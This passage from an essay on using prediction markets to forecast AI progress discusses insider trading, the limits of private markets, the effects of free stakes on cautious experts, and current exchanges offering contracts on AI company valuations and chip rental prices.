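The case against letting insiders trade is strongest when ordinary traders cover the losses. With an automated market maker, an outside expert can trade safely after an insider but may find little left to earn. Suppose b is $1,000, the price is 0.30, and an insider knows that AI will miss the milestone. The insider can push the price almost to zero and collect nearly $357. The sponsor then has an accurate forecast and no longer needs the outside expert's opinion on that question.

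Whether a market should admit insiders depends on what they know. They are worth admitting for a question such as a release date if their employer permits it, and the obvious place is an internal company market like those Hewlett-Packard and Google have run. For a question about 2045, insiders know little that would decide the outcome, so excluding them does little to protect other traders.

Excluding traders who have private information mainly helps experts who are afraid of betting against them. It does not make anyone's probabilities clearer, though it may help people who feel ignorant mainly when they compare themselves with someone who knows more.

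### Keeping trades secret

Anonymous trading could attract experts who worry about their reputation, and the experiment with DVDs suggests that it may also make people less reluctant to bet when the odds are unclear. But anonymity also makes it easier for insiders to take part, so an expert who fears informed opponents may prefer a market where everyone trades under their own name.

Even if a market withholds traders' names, others may be able to work out how someone bet. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, consider an employee who expects their own team's product to fail. Selling tickets on its success could insult colleagues or anger managers. An automated market maker changes its price after every trade, so someone who knows when the employee was trading can see which way they bet. The organiser could hide this by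 adding random noise to the price, but traders could then profit by buying when the noise made tickets too cheap and selling when it made them too expensive.

Cummings and colleagues proved that, under general conditions, a prediction market's sponsor can't both limit its loss and keep trades private for long. They measure privacy by how many times more likely any pattern of prices could become if one person had traded differently, so a factor of 1 means perfect privacy. If the sponsor limits its loss, this factor has to grow faster than the number of trades, and the protection soon becomes worthless in a busy market.

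A one-off contest avoids the problem. Each person submits one probability and a stake, and the organiser divides all the stakes, giving more to those with more accurate forecasts. Cummings and colleagues designed a version with random payments, which keeps forecasts private and still rewards honesty on average. However, increasing the privacy makes a person's payment depend less on their own forecast. The winnings also come entirely from participants' stakes, so an expert who fears better-informed opponents has a reason to stay away.

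### Easier questions and free stakes

Precise, short-term questions are the best way to make the odds clearer to experts. An expert might consider anything from 10% to 60% reasonable for a milestone in 2045, but only 25% to 35% for a result on a published test next year. If tickets on both questions were priced at 0.20, the expert would ignore the distant question and buy tickets on the test until the price reached 0.25. Short-term questions also tie up money for less time and give experts practice in checking their forecasts against results.

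The drawback is that insiders know most about short-term questions. An organiser can reduce the problem by asking about next year's official employment figures, or about a test outsiders will write and run after trading closes. Neither directly measures the arrival of transformative AI, so the organiser gains willing traders but has to ask about something less important.

Sponsors could also give experts money to bet with, which would help people who can't afford to tie up their savings or who hate losing money. This works less well for an expert who follows the maxmin rule. Suppose the sponsor gives $154 to an expert with a range of 10% to 60%, when the price is 0.30 and b is $1,000. The expert can buy 154 tickets on each outcome for $154 in total and get $154 back whatever happens. These purchases leave the price unchanged, so the sponsor has spent $154 without learning anything from the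 expert.

If the sponsor lets the expert buy only one kind of ticket, the $154 buys either 442 tickets on the milestone or 214 against it. At the worst reasonable probability for each bet, the tickets on the milestone are worth $44 and those against it $85. The expert therefore bets against the milestone and lowers the price to about 0.26, even if their best guess is 30% and they agreed with the original price. Free stakes can make a cautious expert trade, but the trade may make the forecast worse.

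### Markets in AI today

Several real-money markets now let people bet on the AI industry, mostly through company valuations and the cost of computing power. One is MNX, a cryptocurrency exchange built for this purpose. According to Digital Today, Stephen Grugett and Ian Phillips, who co-founded the play-money market Manifold, started MNX in autumn 2025 and raised $6.4 million. MNX matches orders in batches every 200 milliseconds, so traders gain little from being slightly faster. In March 2026, *Open Thread 423*, on Alexander's blog, announced it as a market where sophisticated traders could bet on AI test results and computing prices.

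On 13 October 2026, MNX launched contracts on the valuations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot that run until the end of 2027. BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026) reports that the exchange did not yet serve US customers. Traders can take positions worth up to three times their deposit. This ties up less money, but at the maximum position size, a price move of about a third in the wrong direction wipes out the whole deposit.

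If a company is still private when its contract ends, MNX will use valuations from funding rounds or from sales of existing shares. As a last resort, it can set the price itself. An expert who already worries about disputes over who won may dislike that clause. Employees who know about a coming funding round would also have an obvious advantage.

Other exchanges offer similar bets. *Mantic Monday*, also on Alexander's blog, tracked bets on two of them in early 2026, after the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On Ventuals, the company's predicted value at its initial public offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. On Polymarket, the estimated chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%. An expert who thought the market had overreacted had only a short time to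 profit.

Markets in computing power may attract more people who trade for reasons other than a forecast. CME Group, a large US exchange operator, planned to begin trading two contracts on 5 October 2026, based on the cost of renting Nvidia chips. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) describes them as a way for businesses to manage that cost. A company that needs thousands of chips next year may accept a slightly unfavorable price to protect itself against a sharp rise. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, such customers let a dealer narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, and they give experts someone to profit from without a sponsor funding the market.

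These contracts suit an expert whose forecast has clear consequences for next year's chip prices or for a company's value. An expert who gives AI a 30% chance of passing a scientific milestone by 2030 would first have to work out what that implies for chip rents or for Anthropic's valuation at the end of 2027. Other uncertainties, such as the supply of new chips, would widen the range of reasonable answers. An expert who finds the odds on the milestone too unclear to bet on will probably find these contracts at least as hard to bet on.
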